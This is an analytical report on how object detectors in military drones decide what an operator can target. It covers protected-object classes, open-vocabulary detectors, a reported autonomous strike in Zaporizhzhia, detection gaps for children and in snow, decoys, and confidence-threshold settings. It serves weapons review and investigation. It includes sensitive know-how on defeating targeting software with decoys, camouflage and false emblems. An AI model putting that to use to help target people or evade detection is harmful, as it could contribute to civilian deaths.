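According to Bradley (2021) in *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, the Australian system Athena AI identifies people and places that soldiers must not target, such as surrendered troops and hospitals. McLaughlin adds that it can draw boxes around red cross and red crescent symbols and detect whether people are standing, lying down or raising their hands.

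But Athena AI appears to warn the operator without blocking the choice. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that alerts an operator to signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury. The paper mentions no lock that would stop the operator from selecting a protected object. Stephen Bornstein, who co-founded the company and co-wrote the paper, later told Inside Unmanned Systems (*Eyes at the Edge*) that Athena AI makes it possible to call off a strike, for instance if a civilian enters the strike radius, but that a human must still authorise the use of force.

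There is little evidence of how well this works. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector marking the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This demonstrates that a detector can learn the symbol, but not how often it would find a muddy one from a moving drone. Bornstein says that Athena AI led to "both faster and more lawful decisions" in a government exercise with soldiers who direct air strikes, but gives no figures. Roberson and colleagues publish no error rates for the protected classes.

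Warnings may also have less effect than their designers hope. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed video clips to 81 Australian cadets in two rounds and asked them whether to shoot. Some clips carried mock AI labels, correct or incorrect, and the labels made no significant difference. The scenes were simple and the cadets could see them well, so a "medical" label on a grainy drone picture might matter more. Still, a developer who relies on such a label should test whether it changes what operators do.

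Distance also limits how much a protected class can help. Suppose a hypothetical camera has an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view. At 500 metres, the image covers a width of about 577 metres, or 2.2 pixels per metre. A six-metre ambulance is then about 13 pixels long, and a one-metre red cross on its side is about two pixels wide. At 100 metres, the cross would be about 11 pixels wide. The detector may therefore label the ambulance a van, and the operator may lock onto it, well before the emblem is readable. For the protected class to help, the software must keep checking for emblems after lock-on and be able to break off the attack.

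Many protected vehicles show no emblem. Chatham House notes that Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that their medical personnel stop displaying it after a series of Taliban attacks, and stresses that protection comes from the law, not the emblem. Suppose half the ambulances in an area display an emblem and the detector recognises 60% of those. It would flag only 30% of the ambulances (0.5 × 0.6), and the other 70% would look like ordinary vans to the operator. An operator used to getting warnings might trust those vans' labels more than before.

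The block can also shield military targets. If the detector mistakes a red tarpaulin on an army truck for a cross, the operator cannot select the truck, and an enemy who learns of the rule can paint crosses on trucks. Just Security acknowledges the danger of misuse but argues that it does not remove the duty to protect civilians. A designer could let the operator override the block after a second check, which would turn it back into a strong warning.

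The same article, which covers US practice, finds that the Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and that protected emblems appear to be missing from training sets. It proposes pass/fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails no more than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 passes in a row. They would also have to vary the distance, angle and lighting, since 300 near-identical trials would show very little about how the software performs in other conditions.

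### Adding an "unknown object" class

Another remedy is to let the detector draw boxes around things it cannot name. The radar vehicle, the ambulance and the bus would each get a box labeled "unknown". At least one military display already uses that label. DevDroid's movement mode does something similar for anything that moves.

This works well on the invented road, where the operator would have ten boxes, six of them around military objectives. Recall would rise from 5/6 to 6/6, and precision would fall slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. The ambulance would also no longer be mislabeled, which may be the greatest benefit.

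Real roads contain many more objects that are missing from the detector's class list. If sheds, wrecks and hay bales added five more boxes, precision would drop to 6/15, or 0.40, and the operator would have to search a crowded screen. The "unknown" label also helps only if the detector assigns it to the right objects. An ambulance that looks enough like a van will still appear as a van, because the network will give the van class a high score.

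The designer then has to decide whether the operator can select an unknown object. If so, the operator can attack the radar vehicle, but the label doesn't help identify it. If not, the box only draws attention to an object that the operator can't attack through a closed interface. A reasonable compromise would be to make unknown objects selectable only after the operator has looked at them more closely, though an FPV pilot near a jammer may not have time to do so.

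### Typing the class in words

Some newer detectors have no permanent class list. The user types a phrase such as "radar vehicle", and the detector looks for matching parts of the image. One network turns each part of the image into a list of numbers, *v*, and another turns the phrase into a list of the same length, *t*. The detector then compares them, often with this formula:

similarity = (*v* · *t*) / (|*v*| × |*t*|)

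The result is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The networks train on many captioned pictures and learn to give matching pictures and phrases similar numbers. The detector can then sometimes find a type of object that nobody has drawn training boxes for.

A detector that accepts classes as text phrases would let a unit add a radar vehicle on the day someone reports one. The unit could add "ambulance" as a protected class just as easily. But the detector can only match a phrase to things similar to those it learned in training, and ordinary captioned photographs contain few military radars seen from above. Results may also change with the wording, so "radar vehicle", "truck with antenna" and the vehicle's model name could each produce a different set of boxes.

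Typing "wounded soldier" or "enemy fighter" does not make a person's status visible either. The detector would return whoever's appearance best matches the phrase. Such a phrase may be worse than "person", because it makes a guess about legal status look like an observation.

These models also tend to need more computing power than a small detector with a fixed list. Some designs, such as YOLO-World, reduce the load by converting the phrases into numbers before the detector runs. A drone that used this method would still take off with a fixed list, but the unit could change it before the next flight.

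This flexibility makes a legal reviewer's job harder, because testing the detector on "truck" and "tank" shows little about how it will handle a phrase that a soldier types six months later. The reviewer could approve a limited set of phrases, require a test on aerial images for each new one, and have the software record which phrases were active on every flight. These measures reduce flexibility, but without them nobody can establish afterwards what the operator was able to select.

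### The drone that picked out propane tanks

In the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, software appears to have selected a target from its list with no operator present. According to the original New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the drone was probably programmed by people to fly to a particular petrol station, where it probably selected its exact target, "most likely propane tanks", because its developers had trained it to recognise them. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

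Several consistent findings support the claim that the drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed three civilians flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, according to the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Ukrainian experts also say they found the target types in the drone's code. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. The reporters photographed computer modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules were its Jetson Orin model, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

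Kateryna Bondar of the research institute CSIS told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia kept using another apparently autonomous drone, the V2U, despite civilian casualties. This seems to conflict with Bondar's statement, possibly because of a difference in what counts as documented.

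If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose the petrol station and the software chose the object within it. A propane tank looks much the same at a petrol station as at an army depot, so the software could not determine from the class whether the tank was a military objective. The published accounts also do not mention a class that would have made the drone turn away from people nearby. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the system was preprogrammed and that its makers had trained it in virtual reality to track specific objects.

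Some experts in Kramer's report argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. A drone that recognised the people at the petrol station and broke off its attack would support their case, but a drone can do this only if its developers put people on the class list as a reason to stop. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have had a list of things to hit.

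Ukrainian experts could read the target types because the module was unencrypted. Investigators who recover an intact computer from a drone should try to extract the detector's class list, which can show what the software was able to mark even if no video survives. Some model files store classes only as numbers, in which case the investigator would have to run test pictures through the detector to find out what each number means.

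## Checking what the training data taught the detector to see

The detector can fail to draw a box around an object whose class is on the list because it learned that class from pictures that look different from the scene below the drone. An assessor therefore needs to know where the training pictures came from and how often the detector finds each class in the conditions where a unit will fly.

### How a truck on the list can go without a box

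During training, a program compares the boxes the neural network draws with those people drew on the training pictures, and adjusts the numbers inside the network to shrink the difference. The network comes to respond to whatever separated trucks from background in those pictures, which may be the shape of the cab or a dark roof against a pale road.

Suppose the detector over the invented road was trained on images of trucks from summer flights. In January, the fourth army truck has snow on its roof and stands on snow, so it no longer looks like a dark rectangle. Its score drops below the threshold, and the operator sees no box around it. Engineers call such a difference between training and use a domain shift. It can also come from the viewing angle, the distance, the camera, camouflage or damage.

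Detectors that use thermal cameras have the same problem. According to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), collections of infrared drone images differ so much in altitude, viewpoint, sensor, weather and time of day that detectors are hard to transfer from one to another. A developer who says only that the training data was thermal drone footage therefore hasn't explained most of what the detector learned to see.

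### How an average score hides a weak condition

In this invented test, each image contains one truck.

| Test images | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 900 | 90% |
| Snow | 100 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 84% |

The detector finds 810 trucks in clear weather and 30 in snow, for a total of 840 out of 1,000. The 84% is correct but depends on the test's mix of weather. For a unit that flies over snow four times out of five, the same detector would find 42% of trucks on average. If the detection rate in snow held for whole passes, an operator with a closed interface could select at most 30% of the trucks on a snowy day.

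With 100 independent images, a measured 30% could plausibly reflect a true figure anywhere from about 22% to 40%. Frames from one video are far from independent, so the same number of frames leaves more uncertainty. *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (2018), which introduced a widely used set of drone videos called UAVDT, reports about 840,000 boxes but only about 2,700 vehicles, or more than 300 boxes per vehicle. An assessor should ask how many flights and vehicles a figure covers, because a large number of frames can make a narrow test look broad.

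### Recall at different distances

Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, directly measured recall for a rescue drone that looks for people on a Croatian mountain. Recall was about 0.95 when each pixel covered at most 2.5 centimetres of ground. It fell to 0.78 at 3.5–4 centimetres, 0.62 at 5.5–6 and 0.14 at 6–6.5. The last drop is so steep that it may partly reflect a small number of images.

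The hypothetical camera from the ambulance example must be within about 70 metres of a target to capture it at 6 centimetres per pixel or finer. A truck is much bigger than a person, so a detector should find trucks from farther away. But a drone with that camera could be very close to a group of people before its detector drew boxes around most of them.

Dumenčić and colleagues had collected these images in July 2024 and trained the detector on the same collection. In October they flew over the mountain again with the same detector. At 2–2.5 centimetres per pixel, recall had been 0.95 in the July images. It was now 0.68 on one search mission and 0.37 on another. (A third mission gave 0.38, but from only seven labelled figures.)

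Distance can't explain this drop, because the comparison holds the ground area per pixel constant. The October day was foggy, the volunteers were scattered across the mountain, whereas the July group had mostly kept to a path, and some of the cameras were new. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It also tested detection of people seen from above, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to trucks. It does show that an honestly reported test result can greatly overstate how well a detector will work in the same place three months later.

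### Light, weather and viewing angle

Most researchers report average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall over many thresholds into one score from 0 to 100. A lower AP can come from more misses, more false boxes or boxes that fit badly, so an AP of 37 does not mean the detector finds 37% of the objects. *Language-guided Learning for Object Detection Tackling Multiple Variations in Aerial Images* (2025) breaks down the AP of one detector on the vehicles in UAVDT.

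| Condition | AP |
|---|---|
| All test images | 58.6 |
| Day | 65.8 |
| Night | 75.6 |
| Fog | 37.2 |
| Low altitude | 71.9 |
| Medium altitude | 67.3 |
| High altitude | 31.2 |
| Side view | 69.7 |
| View from above | 43.9 |

Surprisingly, the detector did better at night than by day. An older detector in the same comparison did too, so the night videos were most likely easier, perhaps because the drone flew lower. An assessor who saw only the day and night figures might conclude that darkness helps, so it is safer to ask for results under combined conditions, such as night at high altitude.

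In UAVDT, high altitude begins at about 70 metres and the vehicles are ordinary traffic, so we can't use the table to predict how well a weapon will recognise an army truck a kilometre away. But because one detector's AP can range from 31 to 76 within a single benchmark, a manufacturer's overall score is a poor guide to how well a detector will perform on any particular flight.

### Tests on military vehicles

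In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles from two military test sites. The detectors had learned only from civilian pictures, and none could have trained on the military footage because it had never been public. No detector reached an average precision (AP) of 10 on small objects seen from the air, covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. Every detector without extra training scored at least 41 on people and vehicles that appeared large in the frame.

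A detector's performance on small objects matters a great deal for an attack drone. Through the hypothetical camera, the side of a truck six metres long and 2.5 metres high counts as small until the drone is about 130 metres away, and portable jammers may have cut the link well before then.

The AP probably overstates how many vehicles the detectors missed because, as Liezenga and colleagues point out, some boxes scored badly only for leaving out a tank's gun barrel. The result applies most directly to weapons whose developers relied on public data. CSIS reports that ZIR's developers trained it on open-source data, though that may well include combat videos. Detectors trained on Ukrainian battlefield footage should do better. The test also can't isolate the effect of snow, because the snowy site was filmed only from the ground and all the aerial footage came from a milder site.

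Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, changed the appearance of the vehicles more directly. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. On new pictures, it scored an AP of 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. The score fell to 54.1 with foliage and 60.4 with netting, but only to 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Stein and colleagues suggest this is because multi-spectral camouflage leaves the vehicle's outline intact.

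These were mostly close-up photographs taken from the ground, in which the vehicles stayed clearly visible. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. A drone's detector with a single class for armoured vehicles might avoid many of those errors, since confusing two kinds of tank would not change the label. But netting seen from several hundred metres could leave too little of a vehicle visible for the detector to box. The study shows that a detector trained on bare vehicles can do much worse on camouflaged ones, but it doesn't measure what share of netted vehicles a drone would miss.

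Project Maven, the US military's main programme for finding targets with AI, is an older example. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and its success rate fell in other environments. Snow-covered ground looks very different from desert, so a large fall there would not be surprising.

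Maven combines satellite images with other data, so its percentages don't apply to a small drone's camera. They are also out of date. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the programme's main contract passed $1 billion in May 2025 and that Maven now serves commands across the US military. A reviewer would need new figures, broken down by terrain.

### Whether detectors miss children more often

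Research on self-driving cars has repeatedly found that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found this in all 24 of the best-performing methods. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight newer detectors on street photographs showing 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children. At night the figures rose to 37.7% and 63.2%, although the one dataset shot entirely at night contained only 68 children.

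Because adults made up 97% of the people, the overall miss rate works out to about 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults. Better detectors did not close the gap between adults and children either. One of the most accurate missed about 5% of adults but 26% of children.

Children are smaller, and Li and colleagues found that the people the detectors missed tended to have smaller bounding boxes. The 2019 paper adds that training pictures contain fewer children and that children run, play and bend down more. An assessor can separate the effect of size from that of posture by comparing people of similar size in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) sets out to do this, sorting pedestrians by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they face and which joints are hidden.

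Failing to detect a child is dangerous if the operator relies on the boxes to see who is standing near a truck, or if the software is supposed to break off an attack when it detects people nearby. This is true even in a closed interface, where the operator can't select a child who has no box. The published gaps were measured with street-level cameras and might be smaller or larger from the air. A developer who offers a "person" class as a safeguard should measure recall for children separately, from the angles and distances at which the drone attacks.

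### Where wartime training data comes from

Ukraine's main collection also went through a domain shift. According to CSIS, the team behind the defence ministry's Avengers software began in 2022 with footage from fixed cameras along major roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles largely disappeared from those roads, and the models trained on that footage became less useful. The team turned to drone video, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes.

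Volunteers and private companies helped label the new footage under common rules that covered resolution, season and other factors. The team calls the result a "universal military data set". A vetted drone maker can request the part that matches its camera and flight altitude, then train its detector inside the ministry's protected system. Other companies use videos from their own missions or from social media.

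Matching the training footage to the drone reduces the mismatch, but only for that drone. Ukrainian companies sell many guidance modules separately, to fit different airframes. If the camera comes with the airframe, or sits at a different angle on it, the detector may receive images unlike those it was trained on. The assessor should ask for results from the complete drone in the configuration that units fly.

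Combat footage also over-represents what crews have already found and attacked. Imagine that half of an enemy's trucks stand in the open and half under trees. Drone crews find and film 80% of the trucks in the open but only 10% of the hidden ones. The share of hidden trucks in the footage is then

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%.

If a detector finds 90% of trucks in the open and 20% of hidden ones, a test on this footage gives a recall of about 82%, but its recall over all the enemy's trucks is only 55%. The test result is higher because the test set lacks most of the trucks that are hard to find.

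Labelling can make the bias worse. If the person labelling the footage doesn't notice a truck under trees, the training program treats that patch of image as background and trains the network to ignore it. If the labeller overlooks a truck in a test image, the detector's failure to find it isn't counted as an error.

No public study measures how strong this bias is in Ukraine's data, but there are reasons to think it is weaker than in the invented example. Reconnaissance drones record many hours of video in which nobody attacks anything. The Avengers team also keeps a separate test set, with pictures of a given tank in other colours, camouflaged, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. That is good practice, but the test set can include a hidden tank only if somebody eventually found it.

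Many civilians have left the areas where the fighting is heaviest, so footage from the front probably contains few buses, ambulances or children. A detector trained on that footage may produce few false boxes at the front but many more in a town behind it.

### Decoys and camouflage

An adversary who can't tamper with the detector can still change what the operator can select. Camouflage keeps the detector from drawing boxes around real targets, and decoys make it draw boxes around things not worth attacking. CSIS reports that both sides often use inflatable tanks, false artillery and advanced camouflage.

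Suppose the detector boxes the four army trucks and one civilian van. If the enemy puts up three inflatable trucks and the detector boxes them all, precision falls from 4/5 to 4/8. If the enemy instead hides two of the real trucks under netting, the van is one of three boxes rather than one of five. Camouflage can therefore raise the share of civilian objects among the operator's choices even if no civilian vehicle moves.

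It is hard to say how well current detectors handle decoys and camouflage. CSIS's report lists them among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, but also states that AI-powered software counters them. Both claims could be true if developers retrain the detectors often enough, and the report describes frequent retraining on new combat data. But that data shows decoys the enemy has already used, and the enemy can build different ones.

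A Russian Lancet drone swerved from an armoured vehicle into a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War lists this among reported glitches in the Lancet's lock-on mode and doesn't mention a decoy. The debris may have resembled the vehicle closely enough to draw the tracker away, or the tracker may have failed for an unrelated reason. Either way, the failure came after lock-on, so it is weak evidence about which objects a detector draws boxes around.

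The institute also notes that the combat footage showed Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but never going after camouflaged targets. The software may have been unable to recognise them, but it is just as possible that the crews didn't see them or that Russia published only its successes. An investigator looking at published strike videos faces the same selection bias as a developer who trains on them.

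### What to ask the developer for

The assessor should ask for recall broken down by class and condition, with the number of flights and separate vehicles each figure is based on. The conditions should include distance, viewing angle, season, weather, light, camera and camouflage, in the combinations the unit expects to meet. No vehicle or flight in the test should also appear in the training data. Where the developer has no data, the entry should stay blank, because an average would hide the gap.

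Such a breakdown is demanding but feasible. *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025) describes 13,353 pairs of ordinary and infrared drone images that cover all seasons, seven kinds of weather and times from dawn to night. Cars dominate the collection, so the figures for a rare vehicle in a rare condition could still depend on a few examples.

The developer should also give the dates of the training and test footage. Footage from two years ago may not include the cages and nets that crews have since added to protect their vehicles from drones, so a detector trained on it may have had no examples of them. If the test footage is equally old, the score won't reveal the problem.

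Each update needs a new test with the same breakdown, since extra training can improve detection in one condition and worsen it in another. When Liezenga and colleagues gave one detector additional training on civilian drone pictures, its AP on aerial footage rose from 17.5 to 27.1, while its AP on ground footage fell from 26.9 to 18.9. The overall score only moved from 27.1 to 26.7, so anyone checking it alone would have missed both changes.

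An investigator should find out which version of the detector was on the drone on the day of the strike. Test results for another version may not apply, because that version might have boxed different objects in the same video.

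## Checking the confidence threshold and the other display filters

The operator may never see a box around an object that the detector found, because software filters detections before they reach the screen. The confidence threshold is the best known of these filters. Raising it can remove a target from the operator's choices even if the detector and the scene stay the same.

### The same road at two thresholds

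Suppose the detector over the invented road produces these scores. It has also mistaken a shed for a truck.

| Object | Label | Score | Box at 0.50? | Box at 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck | Truck | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| Army truck | Truck | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian van | Van | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Ambulance | Van | 0.66 | Yes | Yes |
| Army truck | Truck | 0.61 | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian van | Van | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
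| Radar vehicle | Truck | 0.44 | No | Yes |
| Army truck standing apart | Truck | 0.38 | No | Yes |
| Bus | Truck | 0.31 | No | Yes |
| Shed | Truck | 0.27 | No | Yes |
| Armoured vehicle under netting | Armoured vehicle | 0.22 | No | No |

At a confidence threshold of 0.50, the operator has six boxes, three of which contain military objectives. At 0.25, there are ten boxes, five of which contain objectives. Precision is 50% at both thresholds, so someone who checked only precision would miss the difference. Lowering the threshold raises recall from three of six objectives to five of six. With a closed interface and the higher threshold, the operator cannot select the radar vehicle or the truck standing apart. The truck's exclusion matters legally because it is the truck farthest from the civilian vehicles.

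A developer who counts correct labels instead would get a precision of 5/6 at the 0.50 threshold and 6/10 at the lower one, which seems like a good reason to choose 0.50.

| Threshold | Boxes | Objectives boxed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 8 | 5 | 63% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.20 | 11 | 6 | 55% | 100% |

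Lowering the threshold only adds boxes, so recall never falls. Precision can rise or fall, depending on what share of the new boxes are correct. It falls on most test sets because weak detections are wrong more often than strong ones. On a real road, the detector would probably produce more false boxes at 0.20 than it does in this simplified example.

The size of the trade-off between recall and precision depends on the task. In *TRUE-Colon* (2026), which tests detectors on growths in colon video, one detector had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.40 at a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold chosen for that detector, recall fell to 0.65 and precision rose to 0.58. In other tasks, lowering the threshold can have little effect on precision. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a detector that counts crystal defects in microscope images.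 Lowering its threshold from 0.25 to 0.025 raised counting accuracy from 90.8% to 99.3%, and precision stayed at 96.8% or better. The paper adds that results would differ for images with more lookalikes, and a road with civilian trucks on it has many.

### Why a score of 0.5 need not mean a 50% chance

A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct. To check this, testers sort the boxes into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of boxes that are correct. Here is an invented result for 1,000 boxes.

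| Score band | Boxes | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each band by its number of boxes:

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.12

The score bands are more informative than the summary. Half of the boxes that score about 0.3 are correct here, so a threshold of 0.5 would discard 200 correct boxes from the lowest band alone.

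Calibration errors in different groups of boxes can also cancel out. If boxes scored 0.5 are right 80% of the time for large objects and 20% for small ones, an equal mix looks perfectly calibrated. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) shows that real detectors have such biases and that these hurt their performance. Testers can look for them by sorting boxes by size and position as well as score, as *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes.

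The result also depends on what the testers call a correct box. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in thermal video from drones, where the smallest are about 4 pixels wide and 12 high. A box that is two pixels too far to one side of such a person and one pixel too low has an IoU of only 0.30 and fails the usual test of 0.5. The same shift on a person 32 pixels wide and 96 high gives an IoU of about 0.87. Among boxes that failed the test with no other person close enough to confuse the match, 84% were correct by a distance-based measure. An operator could probably use most of those boxes to pick the right person. Zhang and Su also found that training a detector to lower its scores for such boxes made its calibration worse. The lower scores could also leave small targets below the threshold.

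A good calibration result does not cover objects the detector missed. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) points out that these objects have no score. A perfectly calibrated detector could still miss half the trucks. According to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025), an ordinary detector also does not estimate the chance that an area is empty. An operator who sees no boxes beside a truck therefore has no figure for the chance that nobody is standing there.

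Calibration can become unreliable when conditions change. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that correct detections may then score so low that the software discards them. With detectors that take their classes as typed phrases, the wording alone can lower scores this much. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tests such detectors on crops, the same object could score 0.78 with one phrase and 0.15 with another. At a threshold of 0.25, using the second phrase would remove the object from the screen.

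Testers should check calibration on the boxes that reach the operator, because *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that later processing steps change calibration considerably.

### What the choice of threshold decides

Average precision gives a developer no help in choosing a threshold. Any cut-off can only lower it, so by that measure the best threshold is none at all, according to *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020). The usual method for YOLO detectors is to find the threshold with the highest F1 on a test set:

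F1 = 2 × correct boxes / (2 × correct boxes + false boxes + missed objects)

If only military objectives count as correct, F1 on the invented road peaks at 0.714 with a threshold of 0.35. The operator then has eight boxes, none of which contains the armoured vehicle. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would add the armoured vehicle, the bus and the shed, and reduce F1 to 0.706. An operator with a closed interface could therefore attack the armoured vehicle at a threshold of 0.20 but not at 0.35, although F1 differs by less than 0.01.

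F1 has variants that weight the two errors differently. Maximising F2, which penalises misses more, sets the threshold at 0.20 and leaves the operator with eleven boxes. Maximising F0.5, which penalises false boxes more, sets it at 0.72 and leaves two. Choosing between these formulas is a judgment about which errors matter more, though a developer may see it as a technical choice.

The judgment becomes explicit if we assume calibrated scores and give each error a cost. Let *M* be the cost of hiding an objective and *F* the cost of boxing something else. A box with probability *p* of holding an objective is worth showing if

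*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the detector's scores are calibrated, the threshold should be 0.5 when hiding an objective and showing a false box are equally bad. It should be 0.2 if hiding an objective is four times as bad, and 0.8 if showing a false box is four times as bad. Anyone who sets it to 0.5 has in effect rated the two errors as equal, perhaps without meaning to.

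Even this is too simple for a weapon, because some false boxes can do more harm than others. A false box on the shed might waste a drone, while one on the bus might get its passengers killed if the operator trusts the label. Both count equally as false positives in F1, which also doesn't account for the operator's ability to refuse a false box.

Developers in other fields sometimes say which error they care about. *CAppleNet* (2026), a detector that finds the stem and base of apples on a sorting line, uses a threshold of 0.15 partly because a miss leaves the machine unable to turn the fruit the right way. At a threshold of 0.70, its recall would be only 0.69. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes setting the threshold by the miss rate for pedestrians in the foreground, ideally so that the detector misses none of them on the test data.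 A reviewer can ask a weapon's developer which error they care about and compare the answer with the threshold in the software.

The reviewer should also check that the quoted test results were measured at that threshold. *Configuration*, the settings page from Ultralytics, which publishes widely used YOLO detectors, shows how easily results can come from a different one.

| Default setting | Testing | Use on new images |
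|---|---|---|
| Lowest score kept | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Overlap limit for duplicate boxes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Most boxes per image | 300 | 300 |

In testing, the software reports precision and recall at the threshold with the best F1, even if the finished product will use a different threshold. On the invented road, the developer would report a recall of 5/6 at a threshold of 0.35, but a drone flying with a threshold of 0.50 would have a recall of 3/6. Public accounts of the weapons described so far don't give their thresholds, and the weapons may not use these defaults.

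The same confidence threshold can also have quite different effects in two detectors. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two public detectors on the same 4,306 images. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. A military requirement that specifies only a threshold would therefore do very little to determine how many targets a detector misses.

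Sandireddy instead chooses an acceptable miss rate and calculates the threshold from it. With 99 test trucks and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new truck is like the test trucks, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places among theirs, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10%. For a miss rate of 5%, the fire detectors needed thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42.

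This method lets a reviewer hold the developer to a miss rate, but the guarantee covers only the average. Images with only smoke had a miss rate above 8% even though the overall rate met the 5% target. The guarantee also no longer applies when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes two earlier studies for setting thresholds on familiar data and then using them on unfamiliar scenes. Some of the missed fires had a score of 0.00, so no threshold could have caught them.

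A single threshold for every class also tends to hide more objects from classes that are rare in the training data, because those classes tend to score lower. *One Metric to Measure them All* recommends a separate threshold for each class. On the invented road, thresholds of 0.35 for trucks and vans and 0.20 for armoured vehicles would give nine boxes, including all six objectives. The result is this good only because the thresholds were chosen with the scores already known. *TRUE-Colon* warns against fitting thresholds to the same data used to report results, so an assessor should ask which data the developer used for each.

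### Filters that come after the threshold

Overlap removal can delete the box of a second object as well as duplicates, depending on its overlap limit. Suppose two trucks look equally large and one stands partly behind the other. Each box is 100 pixels wide, and the second begins 25 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes share 75 of the 125 pixels they cover in width, so their IoU is 0.6. The software deletes the lower-scoring box if the limit is 0.5 but keeps both if it is 0.7. The default for new images is 0.7 in an older copy of the Ultralytics settings on DagsHub, and the current default is 0.5. A routine software update could therefore remove a truck from the operator's choices without anyone intending it.

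By default, this deletion happens only between boxes with the same label. If the radar vehicle stands partly behind the army truck that scored 0.74, the operator can be left with one box for both, because the detector labels both as trucks. An ambulance in the same position would keep its box because its label is "van". But Roboflow's *prediction parameters* describes an optional setting that removes overlapping boxes across classes. With that setting, the ambulance would lose its box and the operator would see only the one marked "truck".

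A size limit removes boxes that are too small or too large. NVIDIA's *Reducing Spurious Detections*, from the guide to a video analysis toolkit, suggests size limits to reduce errors such as detecting a tree as a person. The toolkit can also ignore a strip at the top or bottom of the picture, for instance to keep a car's dashboard out of the results. On a drone, the most distant vehicles might appear in the top strip.

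Even a small minimum box size can have a large effect. One rule in the fire study ignored boxes that covered less than 0.1% of the image. When the detectors were allowed to miss only 1% of fire and smoke images, this rule raised false alarms from 9.2% to 19.1% for one detector and from 6.9% to 21.9% for the other. Some of the hardest images contained only a small, distant fire, and the confidence threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch them. If the hypothetical camera in the ambulance example produces an image 720 pixels high, the same limit would hide a truck seen from the side until the drone was about 140 metres away, well within the range of a portable jammer.

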